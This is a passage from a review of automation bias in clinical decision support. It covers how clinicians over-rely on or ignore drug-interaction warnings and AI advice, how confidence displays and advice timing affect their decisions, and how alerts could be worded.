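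These results are still not an argument for switching warnings off. If a system gives wrong warnings in a share x of scenarios and correct ones in the rest, the percentage of dangerous medicines that students miss is

8.3 × (1 − x) + 77.8 × x

This equals the 49.1% they missed with no warnings when x is 0.59, so by this measure the system could be wrong more than half the time and still do more good than harm. Counting every error the students made, including withheld medicines and typing mistakes, lowers the break-even point to about 46%. The calculation assumes that people rely on a tool equally whether it fails often or rarely, which is unlikely.

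Neither interruptions nor longer medicine lists changed the amount of automation bias. The longer lists did not lead to more missed errors even when the system was off, so they may not have made the task much harder.

The experiment shows that people with medical training can be misled in this way, but not how often it happens in hospitals. The patients were fictional and the students had little prescribing experience. The warnings were scripted, not generated by an AI model, and were wrong in half of the scenarios that had them. The students had no time limit and no competing work, so the problem could be worse on a busy ward.

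### Less checking, and looking without noticing

The prescribing system also logged which handbook entries students opened. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) analysed that log in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*. They first excluded the interrupted scenarios, leaving 240 of each type.

| Warnings | Opened the dangerous medicine's entry | Missed the error after opening it | Missed the error without opening it |
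|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Correct | 44.2% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Wrong | 15.4% | 45.9% | 82.8% |

When the system was on but gave no warning about the dangerous medicine, students checked that medicine a third as often as when they knew the system was off. According to *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, students who used the handbook also spent less of their time on it when they received warnings, with 34% for no warnings, 27% for wrong warnings and 18% for correct ones.

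Checking did not always prevent errors. Almost half of the students who opened the right entry when the warnings were wrong still prescribed the dangerous medicine, and almost half of those who opened an entry that contradicted a false warning still withheld the safe one. Researchers in aviation and process control have seen the same thing and call it "looking but not seeing". One explanation is that people who trust a tool put less mental effort into information that could prove it wrong. In a separate analysis, Lyell's team found that students who missed dangerous medicines had a lower mental workload than those who caught them, but found no such difference for commission errors.

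The log allows a rough estimate of how much each cause contributed. Suppose that wrong warnings had only made students open the entry less often, without changing how often they missed the error after opening it or without opening it. The share of missed errors would then have been

0.154 × 35.4% + 0.846 × 57.5% = 54.1%

The actual figures were 47.1% with no warnings and 77.1% with wrong ones. Opening the handbook less often therefore accounts for about 7 of the 30 extra percentage points. Much of the rest came from students who never opened the entry. With the system off, 42.5% of them caught the error anyway, presumably from their own knowledge, but with wrong warnings only 17.2% did. The estimate is crude because the students who chose to look may already have been more careful or more suspicious. Still, it suggests the silent system made students think about the medicines less as well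 as look them up less.

Some overreliance may have little to do with computers. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it came from an AI system or a human expert. A pharmacist who trusts a colleague's wrong answer makes the same kind of mistake, but an AI system's error can affect thousands of prescriptions.

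### Whether experience protects

Lyell's participants were students. In mammography, wrong suggestions also mislead experienced clinicians, but less often. Sánchez describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

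A 2026 eye-tracking study tested for omission errors by having ten British breast-screening readers examine 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The medical students' results were similar when no warning appeared, although reading an image is a different skill from reviewing a prescription. Both studies included far more tool errors than a clinic would normally see, so they show that specialists can be misled, but not how often this happens at work.

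### Pharmacists working with language models

Studies of pharmacists examine decisions closer to those that interaction tools are meant to support. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave six pharmacists in Singapore 40 fictional cases containing 91 prescribing problems, including interactions, wrong doses and duplicated treatments. Four of the pharmacists had two to five years of experience and two had more than ten. Each reviewed seven or eight cases with a language model's notes and a different set without them, at least a day apart.

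The team used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of five models in a preliminary test. It found 51% of the problems alone and 49% when given the hospital's drug guidelines through retrieval, so the team used it without retrieval. Anthropic has since released much stronger models.

With the model's help, pharmacists correctly identified 61% of the problems, compared with 46% alone. The paper presents this as a 32.6% improvement, which is the relative increase; the absolute gain is 15 percentage points. Pharmacists with the model found 66% of the problems that could cause serious harm, about 1.5 times as many as pharmacists alone.

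Pharmacists alone, the model alone and the two together did not differ significantly (p = 0.38). If the three were equally good, chance would produce differences at least this large about 38% of the time. The study included only six pharmacists, too few to show whether the model helps.

Pharmacists' accuracy on dosing problems fell from 52% to 43% when they had the model's notes. The team attributes the fall to differences in dosing rules between countries and hospitals, and to training data that included material neither curated for medicines nor fully up to date. Some pharmacists may have made commission errors by accepting a wrong dose from the model, but the study can't confirm this. Each pharmacist saw different cases with and without the model, so the study can't show whether any of them abandoned a dose they would otherwise have got right. With so few participants, the fall could also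 be due to chance.

*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain. Two junior pharmacists at a Shanghai hospital reviewed 213 real outpatient prescriptions from October and November 2025. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers, had already checked each prescription against the official leaflets for its medicines. For half of the prescriptions, one pharmacist had the model's findings and the other did not. After a two-week break, they swapped roles for the other half.

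With the model, the pharmacists' accuracy rose from 82.6% to 97.2%, and their average review time fell from 2.3 minutes to 1.1. Of the 62 prescriptions with a problem, they found 34 without the model and 61 with it. The model also raised 15 false alarms. The pharmacists dismissed ten and accepted five, so a third of the false alarms led to commission errors.

The result does not extend to drug interactions, because none of the 213 prescriptions contained a clinically significant one. Most of the problems were medicines that did not match the patient's diagnosis. Even with the leaflets in its prompt, the model made false statements about ten prescriptions, and eight of those errors concerned interactions.

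The study also could not detect omission errors caused by the model, because the model flagged all 62 problem prescriptions and the pharmacists never saw a problem it had missed. Students in Lyell's experiment did worst on such problems. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may pay too little attention to unflagged prescriptions, and this may explain some of the time that pharmacists saved in the study.

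Liu and colleagues also say the Singapore study found significantly higher detection with GPT-4. The study itself, by Ong and colleagues, reported no significant overall difference and gave the pharmacists Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Readers who know the study only from later citations may therefore think the evidence is stronger than it is.

### Deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which Qazi and colleagues planted errors in a chatbot's answers to measure how much physicians relied on it. The trial ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from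 ChatGPT-4o or conventional sources. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Physicians given unaltered chatbot advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. If the whole loss fell on the three cases with flawed advice, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Using the chatbot was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group used it.

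The trial had no group without AI advice, so the 14 points mix two effects. Some physicians may have reasoned worse than they would have alone, while others may have missed the help correct advice would have given. Lyell's experiment separated the two effects by including scenarios with no warnings. The trial shows that training did not remove the problem, but without an untrained group it can't show whether training reduced it.

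Cues about how accurate the advice is likely to be may offer some protection against overreliance. They raised scores by 7.6 points in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1.

Citations can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the model's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

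In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the sources supported the model's answer, but abandoned it in 15 of 23 cases when they thought that at least one did. The researchers did not assign citations at random, so the questions with convincing sources may have been harder. But the pattern makes sense, because a physician who reads the source has followed safety advice. Misread research, which reviewers have found in OpenEvidence's answers, would be hard to catch this way.

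### When prescribers ignore warnings

Ignored warnings are a more familiar problem in hospitals than overreliance. Prescribing software gives so many unhelpful warnings that doctors stop paying attention to them, which is known as alert fatigue. Ong and colleagues cite override rates of up to 95% for safety alerts in general. That is the top of the range and covers more than interaction warnings, so it can't be taken as the usual override rate for interaction warnings.

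An override rate is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the warnings were correct. In the earlier example, 15% of the tool's warnings are correct, so a perfect prescriber would override 85 out of 100. A prescriber who overrides 95 dismisses at least ten of the 15 correct warnings, yet up to 85 of those 95 overrides (89%) would be justified. A hospital could therefore truthfully report that most of its overrides were appropriate even though its prescribers ignored two thirds of the correct warnings.

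The experiments show the same effect on a small scale. In Lyell's study, students overrode about 8% of the correct warnings and roughly a third of the false ones. About four in five overrides were therefore justified, partly because half of the warnings were false by design, but the students still obeyed most of the false warnings. In the Shanghai study, the pharmacists overrode 11 of the 77 warnings and were right in ten cases.

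Lyell and colleagues found that students who dismissed correct warnings often gave reasons that did not address the danger, such as the condition the medicine was meant to treat ("vomiting") or that the patient already took it. Students who dismissed false warnings more often wrote that the handbook listed no such problem, which shows that they had checked.

Even when the interaction is real, an override can be the right decision. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic to someone on warfarin may have already arranged an extra blood test. The software records an override whether or not the doctor arranged the test, so someone has to read the patient's notes to find out whether the override was safe.

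Sánchez argues that a very low override rate could mean that the tool is accurate, that clinicians accept its output uncritically, or that the workflow leaves them no chance to disagree. He recommends studying override rates alongside clinical audits rather than using them alone to measure performance.

His review also describes a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone outside the company that made it had evaluated it. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, and it missed two thirds of sepsis cases. It was reasonable for doctors to ignore most of its alerts, but they risked missing a very sick patient if they took the absence of an alert as reassurance.

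Alert fatigue may get worse when an accurate tool is used where errors are rarer. In the Shanghai study, about 80% of the model's own warnings were correct, because 29% of the prescriptions had a problem. Liu and colleagues calculate that if only 5% did, about 35% of the warnings would be correct. Pharmacists would then have good reason to dismiss about two out of three warnings.

People also ignore good advice from chatbots, even though chatbots don't interrupt them. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic cases, physicians with access to it scored 76%, and physicians without it scored 74%. The trial did not measure why access helped so little, but physicians may have dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. In the dermatology study, physicians who were wrong at first still gave a wrong answer in about a third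 of the cases where the model was right.

### Fewer and better warnings

A smarter tool that warns less often could reduce alert fatigue. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, a collection of hospital case studies, describes the use of MedAware, a machine-learning system that looks for medication risks, at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. MedAware gave close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's old rule-based software. Its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes.

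The last figure could mean changes per alert or changes in total. Suppose the old software gave 10,000 alerts and doctors changed the prescription after 1% of them, making 100 changes. The new system would give about 100 alerts. If each alert was eight times as likely to lead to a change, there would be about eight changes in total. For total changes to rise eightfold, those 100 alerts would have to produce 800 changes. If each alert leads to at most one change, an eightfold rise is possible only if doctors acted on no more than one in 800 of the old alerts. The per-alert reading is more plausible, and it would mean doctors changed far fewer prescriptions than before. That is an improvement only if most of the changes no longer made were unnecessary.

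A new tool that gives fewer warnings does not necessarily cover less. At two academic hospitals in Boston, 68.2% of MedAware's alerts concerned problems that the existing software would not have flagged. Reviewers checked a sample of the alerts against patients' records and judged 79.7% of the sample clinically valid. Neither figure measures how many dangerous prescriptions MedAware missed.

Those misses matter more as people learn to trust the tool. Lyell and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Bailey and Scerbo in which people monitoring highly reliable automation were worse at noticing when it failed. Users of a tool that is almost always right get little practice in catching its mistakes and have little reason to look for them.

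To see how the two effects can combine, suppose a hospital has 1,000 dangerous prescriptions. The old tool flags 950, but tired prescribers act on only 10% of those warnings. Because they don't trust the tool, they catch 51% of the 50 it misses. A smarter tool flags only 800, and prescribers act on 92% of those warnings but catch only 22% of the 200 it misses. The 51%, 92% and 22% come from students in Lyell's experiment who received no warnings, correct warnings and wrong warnings, respectively. The other figures are invented.

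| | Old tool | Smarter tool |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped after a warning | 95 | 736 |
| Stopped without a warning | 25 | 44 |
| Reached the patient despite a warning | 855 | 64 |
| Reached the patient without a warning | 25 | 156 |

The smarter tool stops 780 dangerous prescriptions, compared with 120 for the old tool, so in this hospital it is much safer despite the extra reliance. But six times as many dangerous prescriptions reach the patient without any warning as with the old tool. The smarter tool's advantage depends on how bad the fatigue was. If prescribers had acted on 80% of the old tool's correct warnings, the old tool would have stopped 785, slightly more than the smarter one.

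Drug interaction models do worst on drugs that were not in their training data, so the interactions they miss are likely to involve new drugs. Prescribers also know these drugs least well, so they are least able to catch the errors. Long use of a tool might weaken that ability further. Sánchez cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without random assignment, so a change in the patients might explain the fall. Nobody has shown the same effect in pharmacists.

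The hospital's override records would include the 64 patients whose doctors dismissed a correct warning from the smarter tool, but not the 156 for whom no warning appeared. Liu and colleagues recommend regular audits of prescriptions that the tool did not flag. A hospital could review a random sample of these to estimate how many dangerous prescriptions the tool had missed.

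## Showing uncertainty to pharmacists and prescribers

Audits identify problems that a tool missed, but only after patients have received the medicines. Developers hope that showing a confidence level will prevent some mistakes before then, because a pharmacist could accept the high-confidence advice and check the rest.

Suppose a tool judges 100 drug pairs and gets 80 right. It has high confidence in 70, of which 66 are right, and low confidence in 30, of which 14 are right. A pharmacist who takes over the 30 low-confidence pairs raises the total to 87 by getting 21 of them right, but adds nothing by getting only 14 right, however well the tool reports its confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which decisions did not improve because people also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence. The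 same could happen with new drugs, which are unfamiliar to pharmacists as well as to models.

Few studies have tested how showing an AI's certainty affects clinicians. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each, two of which tested this. In one, diagnoses improved overall but got worse when the AI reported high certainty. In the other, explanations of low-certainty advice helped experts but not less experienced clinicians.

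### The pill-checking trial

The most detailed experiments on pharmacists, from the University of Michigan, tested pill verification rather than checks for drug interactions. Pharmacists compared a photograph of the pills in a filled bottle with a reference picture of the right medicine, then accepted or rejected the bottle. Everything they needed was on the screen, whereas checking for interactions requires knowing the pharmacology or looking it up. The experiments therefore show how pharmacists react to a confidence display, but not how well they would judge interactions.

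Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, randomly assigned 30 licensed US pharmacists to one of two kinds of AI advice. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles with advice and 100 different bottles without it. In each set, 76 bottles held the right pill and 24 held a wrong one. The plain advice showed four boxes, for the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line, coloured green for a match and red for a mismatch. The other kind added a histogram of 50 probabilities, which the model produced using dropout, described earlier. A single green peak meant that the 50 runs agreed on a high probability, and a spread of colours meant that they disagreed.

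The model normally identifies more than 98% of pills correctly. The team chose images of which it identified only 79% correctly, so that pharmacists would see enough errors. In three cases the model misidentified an incorrect pill but still rejected it, so 82 of its 100 recommendations were right. The table shows how often the pharmacists decided correctly.

| Bottle and advice | Bottles per 100 | No help | Plain advice | Advice with histogram |
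|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pill, AI rejects it | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Right pill, AI accepts it | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrong pill, AI accepts it | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pill, AI rejects it | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All bottles | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

The column for no help has one figure for all wrong pills and one for all right pills, because those bottles came without advice.

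Lester and colleagues concluded that the histogram protected pharmacists against bad advice to accept a wrong pill. But each group had only 15 pharmacists, and each pharmacist saw only two such bottles. The group with the histogram got 25 of its 30 decisions right, and the group without it got 23. If the histogram made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about three times in four.

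The histogram indicated high certainty for those two bottles, according to *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025), a separate report on the same trial. Anyone who relied on the histogram would have accepted the wrong medicine.

The evidence for the histogram is better among the wrong pills that the AI correctly rejected. Pharmacists with the histogram caught 317 of 330, and those with plain advice caught 303. Plain advice still led to slightly more correct decisions overall, because pharmacists with the histogram rejected more correct pills.

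| Errors per 100 bottles | No help | Plain advice | Advice with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills accepted | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Right pills rejected | 4.1 | 3.5 | 5.7 |

On these figures, the histogram is the better choice if accepting a wrong pill is more than about twice as bad as rejecting a right one, and it surely is. But wrong pills are much rarer in a real pharmacy than in the trial. If 1% of bottles held a wrong pill, and pharmacists and the AI performed as they did in the trial, pharmacists using the histogram would reject about 65 more right pills for each extra wrong one they caught.

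Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram introduced doubt and made pharmacists cautious. However, Kim and colleagues report that whenever the AI accepted a correct pill, the histogram was a solid green bar, so pharmacists who rejected those pills were not responding to any uncertainty displayed for them. The display may have made them warier in general, or the two groups may have differed. The histogram group was younger (average age 36, against 43), and five of its 15 members worked in hospitals, compared with one in the other group.

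Two other studies suggest that showing uncertainty can lower people's confidence whether or not they are right. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), staff who saw the uncertainty in a forecast felt less confident in their decisions, and their confidence was not significantly related to how well they performed. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites a study in which hedged wording made people accept an AI's answers less often but did not make people more accurate.

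### Faster decisions and longer looks

Lester and colleagues found that pharmacists decided faster with the histogram than with plain advice in all four situations, by between 0.3 and 1.9 seconds. Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, used webcams to track the same pharmacists' eyes. Those with the histogram looked at the photograph of the filled bottle for a median of 0.92 seconds, compared with 0.80 for those with plain advice. Tsai and colleagues read this as extra mental effort and favoured the plain display, while Lester and colleagues preferred the histogram.

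A pharmacist could look at the pills a little longer and still decide sooner, because the time until a decision and the time the eyes rest on one picture are different measurements. Decisions took roughly five to nine seconds on average, but the median gaze times for all parts of the screen add up to less than two seconds.

Longer looks at the filled bottle may also be a good sign. Pharmacists with plain advice looked at it for as long as they did with no help, and those with the histogram looked longer. By contrast, the students in Lyell's prescribing experiment checked less when they had warnings. The faster decisions are harder to attribute to the histogram, because the analysis did not adjust for the seven-year age difference between the groups.

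Kim and colleagues asked the pharmacists to rate their trust in the AI from 0 to 100 after each bottle, once they had learned whether their decision was correct. Those shown the histogram trusted the AI more by the end, but their average trust over the session was not significantly higher (76.9 against 70.3).

One result shows that a confidence display can lower trust in correct advice. When the AI correctly rejected a wrong pill, trust rose among pharmacists who saw plain advice and fell among those who saw the histogram. The histogram was spread out for 16 of the 22 correctly rejected bottles, and several pharmacists commented that mixed colours made them doubt the tool.

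The histogram showed the model's confidence in which product it had identified, not its confidence that the bottle was wrong. A model can split its probability evenly between two products, neither of them the one prescribed, and still give a probability of nearly 100% that the bottle is wrong. Similarly, an interaction model might have low confidence about whether one drug slows another's metabolism or its excretion, yet almost complete confidence that the second drug's blood level will rise. A prescriber needs to see the confidence that the level will rise.

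### Advice before or after the decision

*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 study in which 50 US pharmacists did the same kind of pill check. Each checked 100 bottles without advice, 100 with advice on the screen from the start, and 100 where advice appeared only if their decision contradicted the model's, in which case they could confirm or change their decision.

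Trust changed by about 16 points when the AI contradicted the pharmacist, 6 points when its advice was visible from the start, and 3 points when it agreed and no message appeared. The published results do not cover accuracy, so they cannot show which timing of the advice lets fewer wrong pills through. Veeva's *preventing medication dispensing errors in pharmacy practice with interpretable machine intelligence*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists accuracy and task time among the aims.

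Kim and colleagues report that the timing of the AI's advice significantly affected trust only when the AI wrongly rejected a correct pill. In that case, trust fell by 18 points when the AI contradicted the pharmacist after their decision and by 16 points when its advice was shown from the start. The researchers warn designers that false interruptions annoy experts.

However, the paper may have swapped the labels for the two kinds of AI error. Its stated design gives each pharmacist 16 right pills that the AI wrongly rejected and 5 wrong pills that it wrongly accepted, which makes about 800 and 250 ratings per condition. Its table has fewer than 100 ratings for the right pills and about 800 for the wrong ones. The pharmacists' own first decisions also suggest a swap. They were correct for 96% of the larger group and 76% of the smaller one, and in the earlier trial unaided pharmacists did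 better on right pills than on wrong ones. If the labels are swapped, trust fell most when the AI wrongly accepted a pill, which would be a sensible reaction.

A swap would not affect another result that the table allows. When advice came afterwards, the pharmacists' first decision was wrong in 245 of the 4,774 trials analysed, or about 5%. The AI contradicted them 1,031 times, and in 837 of those cases (81%) the pharmacist had been right. If h is the person's error rate, a is the tool's, and their errors are independent, the share of interruptions that are correct is

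h × (1 − a) / [h × (1 − a) + a × (1 − h)]

At the model's normal error rate of about 1.5%, the same pharmacists would get correct advice in 78% of interruptions. If the person and the tool are equally accurate, the advice is correct in half of them. Advice that appears only on disagreement is therefore useful mainly when the tool is more accurate than its user. An interaction model that is right about half the time on new drugs would mostly interrupt people who had made the right choice.

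Studies differ on whether doctors should see advice before or after making their own assessment. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians diagnosed more accurately when the advice came after, and another in which veterinary radiologists did better when it came first and rarely changed their minds afterwards. The only timing study in the review by Jackson and colleagues also favoured showing the advice first.

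### Reasons and lists of alternatives

A tool can also convey doubt by giving its reasons or naming other possible answers. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared these formats in a study of 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked alone. The other groups received either GPT-4's single best diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

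Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. The single diagnosis added 5.0 points and the list 2.5, and neither gain was statistically significant. When the list's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still gave that diagnosis in 63–80% of cases, although a list might look like the most honest format. They followed wrong advice in 25–31% of cases with the single diagnosis and in about 30% with the reasoning. The team suggests that a list of five options looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others.

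Some of the benefit of the reasoning came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. The reasoning gave no significant advantage on cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format.

### Words and numbers

Verbal labels lead people to overestimate the risk of side effects. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a review of research on medicine leaflets, describes a study of 120 patients taking statins. Patients who read that a side effect was "common" estimated its probability at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% for those given the equivalent number. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. In European leaflets, "rare" means fewer than one user in 1,000.

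Doctors also have trouble with numbers in some formats. *Medicines and society* (2025) cites research in which many newly qualified UK doctors struggled to pick the better of two treatments from relative risks, absolute risks and numbers needed to treat. According to *Beyond Fracture Probability*, physicians often miscalculate positive predictive value from percentages but do far better with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases, such as "of 585 warnings, 90 are correct". Few people could work out the share of correct warnings in their heads from the equivalent percentages, which are a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 95% and 1% of pairs that matter.

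Natural frequencies do not suit every task. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a randomised crossover trial, odds worked better than natural frequencies for combining the results of several tests. Frequencies can also make a risk feel larger. In three of four scenarios in *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, participants thought side effects were more likely when they read frequencies than when they read percentages.

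A relative risk can mislead even when it is accurate. In the Danish study of patients on anticoagulants, NSAIDs roughly doubled bleeding, from about 35 to 63 bleeds per 1,000 patients a year. If that extra risk is spread evenly over the year, a ten-day course causes about one extra bleed per 1,300 patients. A prescriber who reads "doubles the risk" could reasonably imagine a much larger or smaller increase.

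### Severity and strength of evidence

A severity grade describes how bad the harm could be, and an evidence grade describes how strong the evidence for it is. Software that shows only severity can make a weakly supported warning look certain. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, two hospital pharmacists reviewed 647 alerts, nearly all of high severity, and judged 17% inappropriate in content. Twenty-five of those alerts were graded severe although the drug pairs had only a possible or conditional risk of QT prolongation, a change in the heart's electrical activity that can lead to a fatal rhythm.

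Shareef and colleagues compared three databases on hospital prescriptions. Lexicomp rated the evidence as only "fair" for 74% of the interactions it found, and Micromedex did so for about 60%. Drugs.com gave no evidence ratings, so its users see a severity grade such as "major" without learning whether it is based on a clinical trial or an inference.

*High-Throughput Computing to Detect Harmful Drug-Drug Interactions in Older Adults*, a plan for a large study of health records, separates well-supported signals from tentative ones. It calls a signal "evidence-supported" when pharmacology, good population studies and reference tools all agree. A signal is "emerging" when these sources conflict, when there is little data on high-risk patients, or when it comes from spontaneous reports that no clinical study has confirmed. The plan uses these categories to decide what to investigate, but software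 could also show them beside the severity grade. A prediction supported only by a model's score would need a weaker label than either.

### When no warning appears

*Unveiling Drug-Drug Interactions in Dental Patients* notes that DrugBank's online checker attaches a caution to the result "No interactions found" because the result does not establish that two drugs are safe together. Lexicomp goes further by separating pairs that need no action from pairs with no known interaction, according to *Incidence, burden, and associated factors of severe potential drug–drug interactions*. A result of "no known interaction" still does not show whether the pair has been studied.

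In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complained that AI software always gives an answer and never returns "I don't know." A blank screen can mislead in the same way. At least five situations can produce one, and each needs its own message.

| Situation | Possible message |
|---|---|
| A study in people found no meaningful interaction | Studied in people: no meaningful interaction |
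| The drugs interact, but the effect is too small to matter | Minor interaction: no action needed |
| The database has no entry, and its editors know of no study | Not studied |
| The database does not include one of the drugs | Not checked: medicine missing from database |
| An interaction model abstained | Model could not assess this pair |

Showing a message for every pair of medicines would make the useful messages hard to find. For a patient on eight medicines, one line below the medicine list would be enough, such as "21 pairs checked, no action needed. 7 pairs not studied, all involving the new medicine." This line should not interrupt the prescriber.

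### One warning, written badly and well

Suppose a doctor prescribes ibuprofen to a patient who takes the anticoagulant rivaroxaban. A poor warning might read:

> SEVERE INTERACTION: rivaroxaban + ibuprofen. Confidence 0.90. Doubles risk of bleeding. Press OK to continue.

The doctor cannot tell whether the 0.90 is the chance of an interaction, the chance of a bleed or only a model's raw score. "Doubles" gives no starting risk, "severe" gives no idea of the evidence, and the only action on offer is to dismiss the warning. A better version would be:

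An alert for a patient taking rivaroxaban and ibuprofen could recommend a different painkiller if possible, such as paracetamol, because the combination can cause bleeding, which is sometimes serious. It would show that about 35 of every 1,000 patients on an anticoagulant bleed over a year, compared with about 63 if they also take an NSAID throughout. It would rate the evidence as strong, based on the known effects of both drugs and a non-randomised study of 51,794 patients. If the patient needs ibuprofen, the alert would recommend using the lowest dose for the shortest time, asking about past ulcers, and telling the patient to report black stools.

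This version starts with the action, so a doctor who reads only one line still gets the advice. The evidence is on the same screen because doctors might not open a link, just as participants in Lyell's experiment often didn't open the handbook. The longer text takes longer to read, so a hospital should reserve it for drug pairs where the prescriber has a real decision to make.

If the only basis for the warning were an interaction model's score, the evidence line would have to change:

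> The evidence for this interaction is weak. A computer model predicted it, and nobody has studied it in people. Of 100 warnings like this one, about 15 are correct.

The figure of 15 comes from the invented tool described earlier, so a hospital would need to measure its own. If one of the drugs was missing from the model's training data, the figure should come from tests on drugs that were also left out of training, or the warning should omit the figure.

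The developers could instead write that 85 of 100 such warnings are false alarms. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested a similar contrast with 175 students, some of whom learned that an AI was "20% wrong" and others that it was "80% correct". It concludes that warning people about errors makes them less likely to pick up an AI's bias. But emphasising the false alarms in an interaction warning could lead doctors to dismiss the 15 correct warnings too. To choose between the two versions, a hospital could show prescribers a mix of correct and false warnings and count how many of each kind they follow.

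## Checking that a predicted interaction is real

A warning based only on a model's score needs better evidence before doctors act on it routinely. For interactions that change blood levels, drug companies gather that evidence in a set order, starting with laboratory tests, then calculation and simulation, and finally a study in people. There is no such sequence for interactions in which two drugs combine their effects, and researchers often discover these only after the drugs have been in use for years.

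### Laboratory tests

The order comes from M12, the guideline on blood-level interactions introduced earlier. FDA's *ICH M12 Drug-Drug Interaction Studies Final Guidance* (2024) describes it as the first globally harmonised guideline on the subject. The EU edition, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH M12 Guideline on drug interaction studies* (2024), took effect on 30 November 2024. Under M12, a company should generally know which enzymes break down a new drug before testing it in patients. Before larger trials, it should also know whether the drug blocks any of the common enzymes and transport proteins.

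To test whether a drug blocks an enzyme, scientists mix it with human liver extract and a substance that the enzyme normally breaks down, then measure how much the breakdown slows. This gives the inhibition constant, the K in M12's first screen. A trained model can suggest which compounds to test first. *Predicting drug-drug interactions with AI* (Russell, 2026), a trade article, cites a model that identified CYP2C9 blockers with about 80% sensitivity and specificity. If one compound in five blocks the enzyme, about half of that model's warnings would be wrong, and laboratory tests would identify the false ones.

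Laboratory results can mislead too, because a drug that blocks an enzyme in a test tube may never reach a high enough concentration in the body to block it there. *Future directions in drug-drug interaction evaluations* also lists weak enzyme blocking among the results that companies find hard to interpret.

### The exposure formula

To estimate the effect in a patient, pharmacologists combine the laboratory result with the concentration of the blocking drug. For a drug that reversibly blocks one liver enzyme, the standard formula is

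exposure ratio = 1 / (fm / (1 + I/Ki) + 1 − fm)

- fm is the share of the affected drug's clearance that goes through the blocked enzyme, from 0 to 1.
- I is the concentration of the blocking drug at the enzyme.
- Ki is the inhibition constant, in the same units as I.

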